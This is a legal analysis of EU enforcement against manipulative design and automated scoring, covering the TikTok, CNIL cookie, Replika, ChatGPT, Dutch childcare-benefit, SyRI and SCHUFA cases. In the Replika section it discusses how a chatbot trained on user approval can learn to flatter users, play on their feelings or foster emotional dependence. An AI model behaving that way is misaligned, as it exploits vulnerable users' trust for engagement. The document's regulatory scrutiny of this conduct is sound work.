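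The EDPB had meanwhile set out its approach more fully in *Guidelines 03/2022 on deceptive design patterns in social media platform interfaces* (2023). It published a draft in March 2022 and a final version in February 2023, which replaced the term "dark patterns" with "deceptive design patterns". The guidelines sort the patterns into six groups, including overloading users with requests, obstructing them and stirring their emotions. The EDPB advises companies to have designers and data protection staff assess interfaces together.

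In one example, which resembles the way chatbots talk, a platform encourages users to upload a profile photo by telling them that they needn't go to the hairdresser first. The Board thought this could sway people who had decided not to share a picture. The National Law Review concluded that the Board dislikes companies making dry interfaces more enticing. If a single cheerful sentence is suspect, a companion chatbot that coaxes personal details out of its users in a friendly tone must be too. But the example also shows that the threshold for unfairness is lower than the AI Act's, since uploading an unflattering photo doesn't cause significant harm.

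France's privacy regulator, the CNIL, has used a simpler test in cases about cookies, the small files that let websites recognise and track visitors. Around New Year 2022, it fined Google EUR 150 million and Facebook EUR 60 million because visitors to Google's French search page, YouTube and Facebook could accept all cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The CNIL reasoned that people want to reach a website quickly, so the extra effort pushes them towards accepting, and their consent is not freely given. On Facebook, the button that completed a refusal was labelled "Accept Cookies".

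In September 2025 the CNIL fined Google another EUR 325 million, partly for showing advertisements among people's Gmail messages and partly for cookies. Google had steered people creating an account towards cookies for personalised advertising and away from those for generic advertising. The CNIL also fined the clothing retailer Shein EUR 150 million, but that case was less about steering. Shein's website placed cookies before visitors had made a choice and kept using them after visitors refused.

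The CNIL could act against these companies without waiting for the Irish regulator, because the cookie rules come from a separate EU directive that is not subject to the GDPR's lead-regulator system. Its test is also easier to defend than the Board's reasoning about TikTok, because counting clicks leaves less room for disagreement than judging whether "Skip" trivialises a decision.

### From a screen to a conversation

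The Board could judge TikTok's pop-ups from screenshots more than two years later because every child had seen the same two screens. A personalised system may show each user something different. In a conversation, it may also spread the steering over many messages, none of which looks improper by itself.

Investigators can still adapt the French test. Suppose Penny, the budgeting chatbot, lets users decide whether it may look at their overdrafts. Investigators open 100 accounts, then ask Penny to start using the data in half of them and to stop using it in the other half. If starting takes one message but stopping takes five, because Penny keeps asking whether they are sure and what they will do without its help, the authority has much the same evidence as the CNIL had against Google.

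Rare tactics are harder to catch. If Penny uses a trick in 5% of conversations, chosen at random, investigators need 59 test conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it uses the trick only on overdrawn users late in the evening, daytime tests from accounts in credit will never reveal it. The authority then needs the company's logs, and has to secure them early because the company may replace the model. The DPC opened its inquiry nine months after the events and could still examine the pop-ups, but a chatbot's behaviour might be impossible to reproduce by then.

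The GDPR also limits what a privacy regulator can do with such evidence. TikTok's pop-ups and the cookie banners all asked people to make decisions about their personal data. A chatbot that makes users feel guilty for cancelling a subscription also processes personal data, since the conversation is personal data, but the decision it distorts is about money. A privacy regulator, unlike a consumer authority, would have to explain why the chatbot's message is unfair processing. That is fairly easy if the chatbot chose the message based on what it knew about the user, and much harder if everyone gets the same one.

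### Addictive design under the Digital Services Act

The same limit applies to endless scrolling. A teenager who watches one more video at midnight is not making a privacy choice, even though the app used personal data to select the video. The EU has pursued this problem mainly through the Digital Services Act, which the European Commission enforces against the largest platforms. The Act bans deceptive interfaces, but not where the GDPR or consumer law already covers the practice. The Commission has therefore relied more on the Act's requirement that those platforms assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to children and to mental health.

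The Commission's first success came 15 weeks after it opened a case in April 2024 about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU, and the Commission did not have to prove that they were addictive.

The case against the main app is more ambitious. In February 2026 the Commission accused TikTok of addictive design, citing features such as infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the personalised feed. By mid-2026 it had made further accusations against TikTok under the Act and pointed to the risk of addiction on Meta's platforms, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The European Commission accuses TikTok of breaching provisions* (2026). These were preliminary findings, which can lead to a formal decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

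To sustain such findings, the Commission will have to show from usage data how the design affects people, which the Board did not do. It can order a platform to explain its algorithms and give access to its data. The feed is much closer to what the AI Act bans than the pop-ups were, because an AI system chooses what each child sees next. But under the Digital Omnibus proposal, the Commission's AI Office would probably handle any case against TikTok's feed under the vulnerability ban, and the DPC could enforce only the GDPR.

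## Replika: a companion chatbot before the Italian privacy regulator

In February 2023, Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, blocked the companion chatbot Replika out of concern for children and emotionally fragile people. In 2025 it fined Replika's maker, Luka, EUR 5 million for an unclear legal basis, a poor privacy policy and missing age checks, but it never decided whether Replika manipulates its users.

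### What Replika offered and what the tests found

Replika gives each user a customised avatar that talks and listens, Pollina and Coulter (2023) reported for Reuters in *Italy bans U.S.-based AI chatbot Replika from using personal data*. The user can make it a friend, a therapist, a romantic partner or a mentor. Its developer, the San Francisco company Luka, promised that it would improve people's mood, calm their anxiety and help them look for love. The app stores recommended it to anyone who wanted a friend without "judgment, drama, or social anxiety", according to the consultancy PwC.

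The case began with detailed press reports of tests of the app, which found no filter for children and replies that were wholly unsuitable for them, according to the Garante's emergency order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023). The Garante then ran some simple checks of its own and found that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and their gender, and that the chatbot carried on even when users said they were under age. Several app store reviewers had complained about sexual content.

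Luka's rules on age were inconsistent. The app stores rated Replika for people over 17. The terms of service excluded children under 13 and required a parent's permission up to 18. The privacy policy mentioned only children under 13. Luka later told the Garante that the minimum age was 18.

The Garante said much less about fragile adults. It reasoned that Replika's advertised features act mainly on a person's mood, and that this could increase the risks for vulnerable people. That is plausible, but the order cites no psychologist or study to support it.

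### What the block achieved

The Garante's president signed the order alone, under an urgency procedure that requires the full board to ratify it within about a month. The order temporarily forbade Luka to process the data of anyone in Italy, including adults, because without age checks nobody could tell which users were children. A chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it, so this amounted to a ban on the service. The order took effect as soon as Luka received it, and ignoring it would have been a crime. On 3 March Luka wrote that it had cut off access from Italy.

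By the end of March, Luka reported that it had added an age gate, rewritten its privacy policy and stopped offering sexual conversations to new users. In June it promised that Italian users would get no sexual conversations when the service returned. Luka would offer them a free version and a paid "romantic" one, and use their payment cards as a further check on age.

On 22 June 2023, less than five months after the block, the Garante suspended it on six conditions. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), its final decision, sets them out. Luka had to:

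- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered
- put an age gate on every registration page
- stop children it had refused from simply entering another date of birth
- let users exercise their data protection rights easily
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s
- submit a plan for letting users flag inappropriate replies.

Only the last condition concerned what the chatbot says. None of the conditions required Luka to find out whether users were becoming dependent on Replika, or to change how the chatbot talks to adults.

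The changes also affected people who were already attached to their companions. Users in Italy lost access. At least outside Italy, Luka let people who had been active on 1 February continue their sexual conversations, but new users could not start any. The published decision does not describe how users reacted. Their reactions would have been useful evidence, because people who depend on a chatbot are likely to show it when they lose access to it. An authority that suspects dependence should also consider whether a sudden block could harm users, and perhaps require the company to tell them where to find help.

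### Why Luka was fined

The fine took much longer than the block. The Garante sent Luka questions in April 2023 and brought formal charges in February 2024. Luka did not reply to the charges or ask for a hearing, but the Garante still took another 13 months to decide. Its workload may explain part of the delay. In 2025 it dealt with 145,846 reports from the public, about 400 a day, according to its *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026).

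The decision covers the situation on 2 February 2023, the day of the emergency order. The Garante found three groups of breaches:

1. **Legal basis.** The privacy policy mentioned contract, consent and other authorisation, but did not connect them to particular uses of data. It gave no legal basis for training the language model. Luka's impact assessment did discuss this, but it was undated and unsigned, so it could not show what Luka had decided before the order.
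2. **Transparency.** The policy existed only in English and did not state how long Luka kept people's data. It might have misled users about whether their data went to the United States. It also implied that Luka made automated decisions about them, which Luka denied.
3. **Age checks.** Luka had no means of keeping children out, although it claimed to exclude them.

The third breach comes closest to the original worry, but the Garante had to express it in terms of data protection law. By letting children in, Luka processed more personal data than it needed to serve adults, and it had not designed the service to prevent this. The Garante therefore treated a sexual message to a 12-year-old partly as a case of excessive data processing.

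The Garante dropped a further charge about children's consent. It concluded that Luka did not have to identify a legal basis for processing minors' data because Luka did not offer Replika to them. This result is odd because the case began with children using the app.

The Garante addresses emotional influence only when assessing how serious the age-check breach was. There it mentions the original press reports and cases of self-harm associated with the chatbot, which foreign media had reported and which had reached judicial authorities. It does not say how many cases there were, how old the users were or what Replika had said to them.

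Two GDPR rules would have brought the Garante closer to the issue of manipulation. The first is the special protection for sensitive data, such as information about health or sex life. The Garante cited it in the emergency order but not in the 2024 charges. Luka had argued that people who volunteer intimate details to a chatbot thereby give explicit consent, and the Garante did not rule on this argument. The second is the fairness principle, which the European Data Protection Board had applied to TikTok's pop-ups more than six months before the Garante charged Luka. The GDPR lists fairness in the same sentence as lawfulness and transparency. The Garante found breaches of lawfulness and transparency but made no separate finding on fairness.

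The Garante also tested the app again before its decision and found that the age checks still had faults. A child could register with a false date of birth and later enter the real one without losing access. Someone the app had refused could get in by using a private browser window and another email address. Replika asked users to confirm their age only when they stated unambiguously that they were under 18. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and the remaining ones in the privacy policy.

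The Garante made the fine public on 19 May 2025 in a press release, *AI*, which also announced a new inquiry into how Luka trains its model. Luka appealed, and the published decision omits the passages on the fine while the appeal is pending. No ruling on the appeal seems to be public, and the Garante's summary of its 2025 work, issued in July 2026, reports no result from the new inquiry.

### Would the manipulation ban cover Replika?

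The AI Act's bans began to apply on 2 February 2025, exactly two years after the emergency order. They do not cover Luka's conduct in 2023, but an authority could apply them to Replika's operation since February 2025. That authority might not be the Garante, because Italy's contact point for the AI Act is its cybersecurity agency. Luka has said it designs its own models, and if one of them counts as general-purpose, the case would probably go to the Commission's AI Office.

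The market condition should be easy to meet. An enforcer would only have to show that Replika was available in the EU after the ban took effect. The Garante proved that Luka had served Italians by citing Luka's own letter, in which the company said it had blocked them.

One part of the file could help show that Replika used a manipulative technique. Luka told the Garante that it improves the model using people's reactions to messages, such as "love" or "meaningless", their ratings of conversations as "happy", "neutral" or "sad", and short extracts from the chats. A system trained to win approval can learn to flatter its users or play on their feelings, and the European Commission recognises that training on human feedback can produce unintended manipulation. The Garante asked what legal basis Luka had for using this data, but an enforcer of the ban would ask what the training had taught the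 chatbot to do.

The file lacks conversations. An unsuitable reply to a child is bad in itself, but it doesn't show that Replika steers people. To show that, an enforcer would need logs or test chats in which, for example, the chatbot gives sulky replies when the user declines to pay for the romantic version. Researchers have since tested companion apps for such emotional pressure.

The ban on manipulative AI may apply to Replika even if its users know they are talking to software, as Luka could argue they do. The Commission accepts that a visible notice reduces the risk of deception, but the ban also covers influence that people recognise and still cannot resist. Emotional attachment may be a good example, since few people stop missing a companion because a label reminds them that it is a program.

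An enforcer would first have to identify the decision that Replika distorted, which could be the decision to pay, to follow harmful advice or to keep talking late into the night. The Garante's file has no figures on any of these. Nobody asked Luka for data on how often people return, how long they stay and when they subscribe, which it presumably has.

The Commission's test would be easier to meet here, because it requires only that the technique can distort behaviour. The timing of the harm also does not matter for addiction-like behaviour, as long as the harm is reasonably likely. The stricter Danish test would be hard to meet when the "decision" consists of months of small choices to open the app.

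**Significant harm.** The Commission gives the example of a companion chatbot that makes its users emotionally dependent, which sounds very much like Replika. The example draws on a 2024 study of harmful behaviour in companion chatbots. An enforcer could use it to explain why the ban can apply, but would still need to prove that the facts assumed in the example are true of Replika.

A second example, which may fit Replika's marketing better, is a well-being chatbot that is meant to encourage a healthy life but pushes some users into exercise so extreme that they risk a heart attack. The Commission would apply the ban if the provider had not taken suitable precautions, even though it meant well. Luka could therefore not defend itself merely by saying that it wants to make people happier.

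The reported cases of self-harm would justify opening an investigation. To prove harm, an enforcer would need to identify the people involved, obtain their conversations with Replika, and probably have a psychiatrist read them.

People who want a chatbot to calm their anxiety are more likely than others to be unwell already. If Replika's users were more depressed than the general population, that would therefore be weak evidence that Replika caused their depression. Better evidence would come from following the same users over time, or from comparing people whom Luka had randomly assigned to more and less emotional versions.

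The Commission's exclusion for unforeseeable outside factors protects a companion app less than it protects most products, because users tell the app about their lives. Luka can hardly claim that a user's divorce was unforeseeable if the user has written to Replika about it every evening.

Luka told the Garante that it had filters for language associated with self-harm, which make the chatbot change the subject or suggest sources of help. These filters count in Luka's favour because they are the sort of precaution the Commission expects, but they also count against it because they show that it foresaw the danger. An enforcer would have to test whether they work. Replika's age check caught only users who plainly said they were underage, and a self-harm filter could also miss indirect statements.

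### Which users does the vulnerability ban protect?

The Garante's phrase "emotionally fragile" covers a wider group than the closed list in the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. Replika's users would fall into different categories:

| User | Protected group? | Evidence in the Garante's file |
|---|---|---|
| Child or teenager | yes, by age | no age check in 2023, unsuitable replies even to users who said they were minors |
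| Adult with a long-term mental illness | probably, as a disability | therapist role, promises to calm anxiety |
| Adult in poverty or heavy debt | yes, by economic situation | none |
| Lonely adult | no | marketing to people who want a friend |

A case against Replika under the AI Act would be strongest for children. Distortion is easier to prove for them than for adults, and the Commission considers them especially prone to forming attachments to AI. Luka's formal exclusion of minors would also matter less. It defeated the GDPR charge about consent, but under the AI Act, what the system does to people counts as well as whom the company wants to serve.

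Luka would reply, with some justification, that failing to keep children out is different from exploiting them. The Commission defines exploitation as objectively making use of a vulnerability in a harmful way, and a missing age check does not do that. The enforcer would need to find a feature that makes use of children's vulnerabilities. One of the Commission's examples is a game that studies how each child plays and gives unpredictable rewards to keep the child playing. A companion chatbot that rationed affectionate replies in a similar way would come close to this example, but nothing in the file shows that Replika did so.

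Whether the vulnerability ban covers an adult user depends largely on diagnosis. Someone with chronic depression may count as disabled, since the Commission includes long-term mental impairments. The Commission gives the example of a therapeutic chatbot that exploits people with mental disabilities to sell them expensive medical products. The ban does not cover someone who is only sad after moving to a new city, even if that person receives the same messages and becomes just as dependent.

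Since loneliness is not on the list, lonely adults have to rely on the manipulation ban, which requires the enforcer to prove appreciable impairment. Defining the target group carefully might make this somewhat easier. Luka's marketing addressed people who wanted a friend with no social anxiety involved. If the average member of that group is lonelier than most adults, that person's judgement should be easier to impair.

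### ChatGPT and DeepSeek

The Garante used the same method against two better-known chatbots. As with Replika, it opened the ChatGPT case after press reports, which concerned a technical fault on 20 March 2023, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). In early 2025 it restricted the two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek, whose chatbot had been downloaded millions of times within days.

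| Chatbot | First measure | Practical effect | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | block, February 2023 | age gate, new privacy policy, limits on sexual chat | EUR 5 million, under appeal |
| ChatGPT | temporary block, 2023 | privacy notice, opt-out from training and age check within weeks | EUR 15 million, annulled |
| DeepSeek | restriction, early 2025 | largely excluded from the Italian market | none reported |

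Neither of the other cases was about manipulation. The ChatGPT decision concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, a data breach and age checks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The charges resemble those against Luka, although people use ChatGPT for tasks such as writing emails, while Replika offers a simulated partner.

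The Rome court suspended the ChatGPT fine in March 2025 and annulled it a year later (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). According to the law firm ADVANT Nctm, the court decided only the first of OpenAI's ten objections, which concerned the GDPR's lead-regulator system. OpenAI had opened an Irish company in February 2024, after the conduct in question but before the fine, and the court held that the Garante had lost its competence once that establishment was recognised. PPC Land, a trade publication, reported that the court never examined whether OpenAI had broken the GDPR. In *Establish, Then Escape?*, the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find the reasoning on competence unpersuasive and warn of an enforcement gap when such products launch.

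This could matter for Luka's appeal. In May 2023 Luka told the Garante that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch regulator responsible. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka had not supplied a company name, an address or any document. On those facts Luka's position is much weaker than OpenAI's. But if Luka could prove that it had a Dutch establishment before April 2025, it might escape the fine without anyone deciding whether the Garante was right about Replika.

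### Protection or proxy?

The main argument for acting early under privacy law is speed. *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* argues that regulators have changed how AI companies operate in Europe even where no fine survived, though without creating precedents. The Replika case supports this. Before the order, a child could register without giving an age. Two months later, Luka reported that it had added an age gate, and it had closed sexual conversations to new users. The Garante needed only press reports and a few checks to get these changes, while an investigation of emotional dependence would have taken months and might have proved nothing. Luka also offered more than the law clearly required, since the GDPR has no rule against sexual chatbots for adults. Being shut out of Italy gave it a good reason to make concessions.

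The opposing view is that privacy law served as a proxy for the real concern, users' emotional dependence on the chatbot, and failed to address it. Lonely adults who talk to Replika every night now have a clearer privacy policy, but Luka could meet every condition the Garante set and still train the chatbot to make them depend on it. Other companies can learn from the decision how to describe their legal bases, but not how far a chatbot may go in playing on a user's affection.

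This objection is much stronger for adults than for children. Working age checks protect children by keeping them out, whatever the chatbot does to its users, though Luka's worked only partly in 2025. Adults can still use the chatbot, so their protection depends on how it behaves.

The GDPR is only partly to blame. In April 2023 the Garante asked Luka about categories of data, storage, security, legal bases and age checks. It could also have asked how Luka measured users' attachment and whether the company used those measurements to sell subscriptions, since both involve personal data and bear on fairness. The inquiry it opened in 2025 gives it another chance. It has asked Luka what risks the company assessed while developing and training the model, and a full answer would have to explain what the model learns from users who press "love".

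## Dutch tax lists and the SCHUFA credit score: privacy law against scoring

Privacy law has produced clearer results on scoring than on manipulation. An investigator can settle most of a scoring case from an organisation's own files, whereas the Garante would have had to study Replika's users to find out whether the chatbot manipulates them. The Dutch privacy regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), fined the finance minister EUR 2.75 million in 2021 and EUR 3.7 million in 2022 for the way the tax administration selected and listed suspected fraudsters. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that the German credit agency SCHUFA may be taking an automated decision just by calculating a score. But no regulator uncovered these practices by itself, and the woman behind the SCHUFA ruling had to sue a regulator to make progress.

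### How the tax office chose which parents to check

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. About 583,000 households received it, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' investigation report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The tax administration paid the benefit first and checked later, which made fraud easy. It increasingly focused on fraud after a gang brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands and collected benefits in their names.

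From 2013 it used a self-learning model to decide which applications to check:

1. Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications.
2. The training produced a scorecard, which gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the childcare centre.
3. Each month the model gave every new application or change a risk score between 0 and 1.
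4. Staff checked the 100 applications with the highest scores by hand.

One indicator was whether the applicant was Dutch. Being foreign could produce a high score only in combination with other indicators. On the May 2018 scorecard, nationality added 8 points or subtracted 1. The official who checked an application could not see why the model had selected it. During the check, the tax administration could withhold the payment and ask the family for documents.

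Staff also used nationality to look for organised fraud. In July 2013 they ordered monthly counts of applicants by nationality. In 2014 they requested data on everyone of Ghanaian nationality who had claimed a benefit since the start of 2013, and 6,074 of them had applied for childcare benefit.

Parents whom officials wrongly treated as fraudsters sometimes had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many were in serious financial trouble for years. The model played a limited part, since a high score led only to a check, and officials decided what to do next. According to the AP, the tax administration's use of applicants' nationality put them at greater risk of being wrongly labelled as fraudsters.

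### A false denial and a fine of EUR 2.75 million

The AP opened its investigation after a tip in April 2017. In July, the head of the tax administration told the AP that his staff held no data on the second nationality of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of the benefits department did not concede until April 2019 that this was partly wrong and partly incomplete.

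That month, AP investigators visited the department, questioned staff and examined its computer systems. They returned in January 2020. Their best evidence was a set of eight scorecards from 2016 to 2019, most of which listed nationality as an indicator. The tax administration said it had used the indicator since 2013, but nobody had documented the model's training before March 2016, so the AP established its use only from that date. An employee had deleted the results of the nationality searches, citing the GDPR.

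The AP assessed the nationality indicator under two GDPR rules. The first requires a public body to process only the data it needs for its task. Nationality matters for childcare benefit because applicants must be Dutch or lawfully resident. But a yes or no to "Dutch" does not show whether a foreigner is lawfully resident, and the AP described a more precise indicator that would have. The second rule is the fairness principle. The AP reasoned that discriminatory processing is unfair, and found that the tax administration had treated comparable people differently, to their disadvantage and without a reasonable and objective justification, both in the model and in the search for organised fraud.

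The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021) set fines of EUR 1 million for each of these two practices. A third fine, of EUR 750,000, was for keeping the second nationalities of Dutch people, which the regulator had advised against as early as 2012. Unlike in the TikTok case, the finding of unfairness affected the fines. The AP thought its usual maximum of EUR 750,000 was too low for discrimination by a public body, so it moved both practices into a higher category. The false statements also counted against the minister.

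The decision came on 25 November 2021, four years and seven months after the tip. By then the minister had admitted the violations. The model had stopped using nationality in October 2018 because the indicator no longer helped predict errors.

### The blacklist

From November 2013 to February 2020, tax administration staff used a database of proven and suspected fraudsters called the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV). Each entry contained a person's citizen number, some standard fields, free text and sometimes an attachment. The information came from anonymous tips, the police, municipalities and the tax administration's fraud detection algorithms, according to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021). The list eventually held about 540,000 entries on more than 270,000 people, including hundreds of children.

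Some people were put on the list without a proper investigation. When officials investigated and found no fraud, they often failed to record that, so the suspicion remained. An entry could lead to closer checks, a corrected tax return or the loss of a benefit. The tax administration also automatically refused some listed people a personal payment plan for their debts. It did not tell people they were on the list, even if they asked to see their data.

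Working documents showed that officials had used Turkish, Moroccan and Eastern European nationality to select people for further tax investigations. Other risk indicators were donations to mosques, and high deductions for medicines by taxpayers whose surnames ended in "-ić".

The tax administration discovered the legal problems before anyone outside did. It found several in a quick privacy check in April 2018, and by January 2019 it had concluded in an internal assessment that FSV did not comply with the GDPR. In May 2019 it tried to limit access by changing the internal link, but it did not switch the database off until February 2020, after journalists had begun to ask questions. Days later, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL published the assessment.

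The AP announced an investigation within days. It obtained a copy of the whole database, watched a demonstration and questioned users and security staff. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2022) followed on 7 April 2022, about 25 months later. It imposed six fines, which together made a record, according to Computable's *AP legt fiscus recordboete op voor zwarte lijst* (2022):

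| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for the list | EUR 1,000,000 |
| Vague purposes | EUR 750,000 |
| Wrong and outdated data | EUR 750,000 |
| Poor security | EUR 500,000 |
| Late consultation of the ministry's data protection officer | EUR 450,000 |
| Keeping data too long | EUR 250,000 |

The case was about an unlawful and badly kept register. The AP called some of the tax administration's methods discriminatory and considered this when judging how serious the violations were, but did not fine it separately for unfairness. The AP also established that officials had labelled people and treated them worse as a result, which is much of what an enforcer of the scoring ban would need to show.

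### SyRI: a court stops a system nobody could inspect

A third Dutch system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), ended in court. It allowed municipalities, the tax administration and other agencies to combine their data on residents to look for probable benefit or tax fraud. The law permitted 17 categories of data, including data on work, debts, housing and education. Software compared the combined data with a risk model and reported people who seemed worth investigating.

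In 2018 the Dutch lawyers' committee for human rights (NJCM) and other civil rights groups sued the state, and the trade union federation FNV joined them. On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim. But the state had refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators, so neither the judges nor the residents could check how it worked or whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

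The claimants won without proving that SyRI had wronged any particular resident. The court held the state's secrecy against the state, although secrecy would normally protect a scoring system from challenge. The court did not decide whether SyRI made automated decisions within the meaning of the GDPR, a question the Court of Justice later addressed in the SCHUFA case.

### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

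SCHUFA is Germany's best-known credit agency. It scores people on how likely they are to meet their payment commitments, and sells the scores to banks and other businesses. It assumes that a person will behave like others with similar characteristics.

After a bank refused her a loan, a woman in Germany asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it delete some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the weights of the individual factors as a trade secret. She complained to the privacy regulator of the state of Hesse, which declined to act against the company. She then took the regulator to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the matter to the EU Court of Justice as case C-634/21.

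The dispute was about Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the Court of Justice rejected this defence where the bank "draws strongly" on the score. It reasoned roughly as follows:

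1. The word "decision" is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. Calculating the score is profiling, and SCHUFA does it automatically.
3. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score leads a bank to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so the score itself affects the person significantly.

The Court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The applicant would then have a right to an explanation only from the bank, which usually could not give one because it does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score. SCHUFA could explain the score but would have no duty to do so.

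Credit scores can still be lawful after the ruling, because Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on explicit consent. But the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether the German provision on scoring was a valid authorisation, and the Court of Justice left that question for it to decide.

### The right to an explanation

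A second case, C-203/22, established what people can learn about such a score. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing EUR 10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had rated the customer's finances as inadequate. Austria's privacy regulator ordered the agency to explain the logic behind its assessment. The agency objected, citing trade secrets, and the dispute went through several courts.

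On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to the customer's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The agency could instead show how far different data would have changed the result. For example, it could tell a customer that three changes of address in two years had lowered the score, and that with only one change, the phone company would have received a favourable rating. If the agency believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

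This right could help people enforce the scoring ban. A customer who is told in writing that moving house lowered their credit score has evidence that the score may rely on data from an unrelated context. Users of Penny, the budgeting chatbot, would struggle to get similar evidence. The GDPR might entitle them to learn that Penny uses data about their overdrafts, but they would not learn this way that the midnight deadline is false.

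### What changed in Germany

In February 2024 the German government proposed a bill to replace the provision the Wiesbaden court had doubted. The bill would have let credit agencies continue to calculate scores, but not from home addresses, names, social network data or payments in and out of people's bank accounts. It would also have required them to tell people which factors had affected their scores most. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed and Germany held early elections in February 2025.

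Practice changed somewhat more than the law. SCHUFA said that most of its business customers considered the score important but not decisive. This may well be true, but SCHUFA has an interest in saying so, because Article 22 does not apply to the score if lenders don't rely on it heavily. A regulator can test the claim by asking a bank how many applicants with low scores it accepted. If it accepted 2 in 1,000, the score is decisive in practice, regardless of the bank's written policy.

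In 2025 SCHUFA presented a simpler score that consumers can calculate themselves, with twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999 points. The company had been under public pressure for years, so the rulings are probably only part of the reason. Being able to calculate the score may help consumers more than a right to object, because they can see a mistake before a bank acts on it.

The SCHUFA ruling also matters for the Dutch tax administration. The AP originally set out to examine the childcare model under Article 22, but based its fine on other rules. The model only selected applications for an official to assess, so a lawyer could have argued that it made no decisions. That argument is weaker now that a score can itself be a decision. In August 2025 the AP asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against Article 22 and other rules, according to the Ministerie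 van Financiën's *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025).

### Is a list an AI system?

The GDPR applies to both spreadsheets and neural networks, but the AI Act's scoring ban covers only AI systems. The Act defines these as systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. It excludes software that only carries out rules written by people.

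The childcare model very probably qualifies as an AI system, even though its scorecard looks simple enough to add up by hand. It qualifies because the model learned the scorecard's points from past applications.

People filled in most of the FSV database, so most of it was not an AI system. Refusing a payment plan because someone's name is on a list is a simple rule, even when a computer applies it. But some entries came from the tax administration's algorithms. If one of those algorithms had learned to recognise fraud and its output put a person on the list, refusing that person a payment plan could fall under the ban on social scoring. The AP had the whole database and could have tried to separate these entries from the others, but it did not need to do so to enforce the GDPR.

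The Dutch state's secrecy about SyRI makes it impossible to tell whether the system would meet the AI Act's definition of AI. SCHUFA has long used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the probability of an event from several factors. The European Commission's guidelines on the definition of AI place some uses of this method outside the Act. But the Act lists AI systems for credit scoring as high-risk, and it would be odd if it didn't cover one of the most common ways of building a credit score. An enforcer would have to establish that the Act covers SCHUFA's scoring before arguing that the scoring is prohibited.

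Denmark's Agency for Digital Government adds in its *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der foretager social bedømmelse* (2025) that the ban does not cover a system that only gathers information for a person to assess later, because such a system does not itself evaluate or classify anyone. An organisation could therefore do a great deal of harm with an old-fashioned blacklist, which is how FSV did most of its damage, without violating Article 5.

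### The ban applied to the three systems

The ban did not exist when the tax administration used its model and its list. If it had, an enforcer might have assessed them, and SCHUFA's score, like this:

| Condition | Childcare model | FSV | SCHUFA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | very probably | only some entries | disputed |
| Evaluation or classification over a period | disputed | yes | yes |
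| Based on behaviour or personal characteristics | yes | yes | yes |
| Score leads to unfavourable treatment | yes, an extra check | yes, such as a refused payment plan | yes, if the lender relies on it |
| Data from an unrelated context | doubtful | for some entries | not normally |
| Unjustified or disproportionate treatment | yes | yes | not normally |

Only one of the last two conditions has to hold.

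The ban applies to scoring over a period of time. FSV contained entries dating back to 2000, and a credit score reflects years of payments. The childcare model is harder to place because it scored each application or change as it came in. Under the Danish guidance, a landlord may not give tenants a continuously updated "social behaviour score" from 1 to 100 based on social media, late-night comings and goings, and data bought from brokers. But the Danish agency would consider the system lawful if it assessed applicants only once and never updated their information. This seems too generous, since a single assessment can draw on ten years of someone's life. The Commission looks instead at whether the data covers a period.

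The Commission evidently thinks a system like the Dutch one can meet the condition. Its examples of banned scoring include a tax authority that uses low income, dual nationality and social behaviour to look for child benefit fraud, then stops the benefit, demands repayment and refuses the usual payment arrangements. A footnote refers to the Dutch scandal. But the example combines several practices. The AP found that the real model considered only whether applicants were Dutch, and treated people with a second nationality as Dutch.

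An extra fraud inspection counts as unfavourable treatment, so it would be enough that the childcare model sent a family's application to an official for checking. The Danish agency requires the score to be a direct or significant cause of the treatment. The model meets that test for the check, but perhaps not for the family's later debts.

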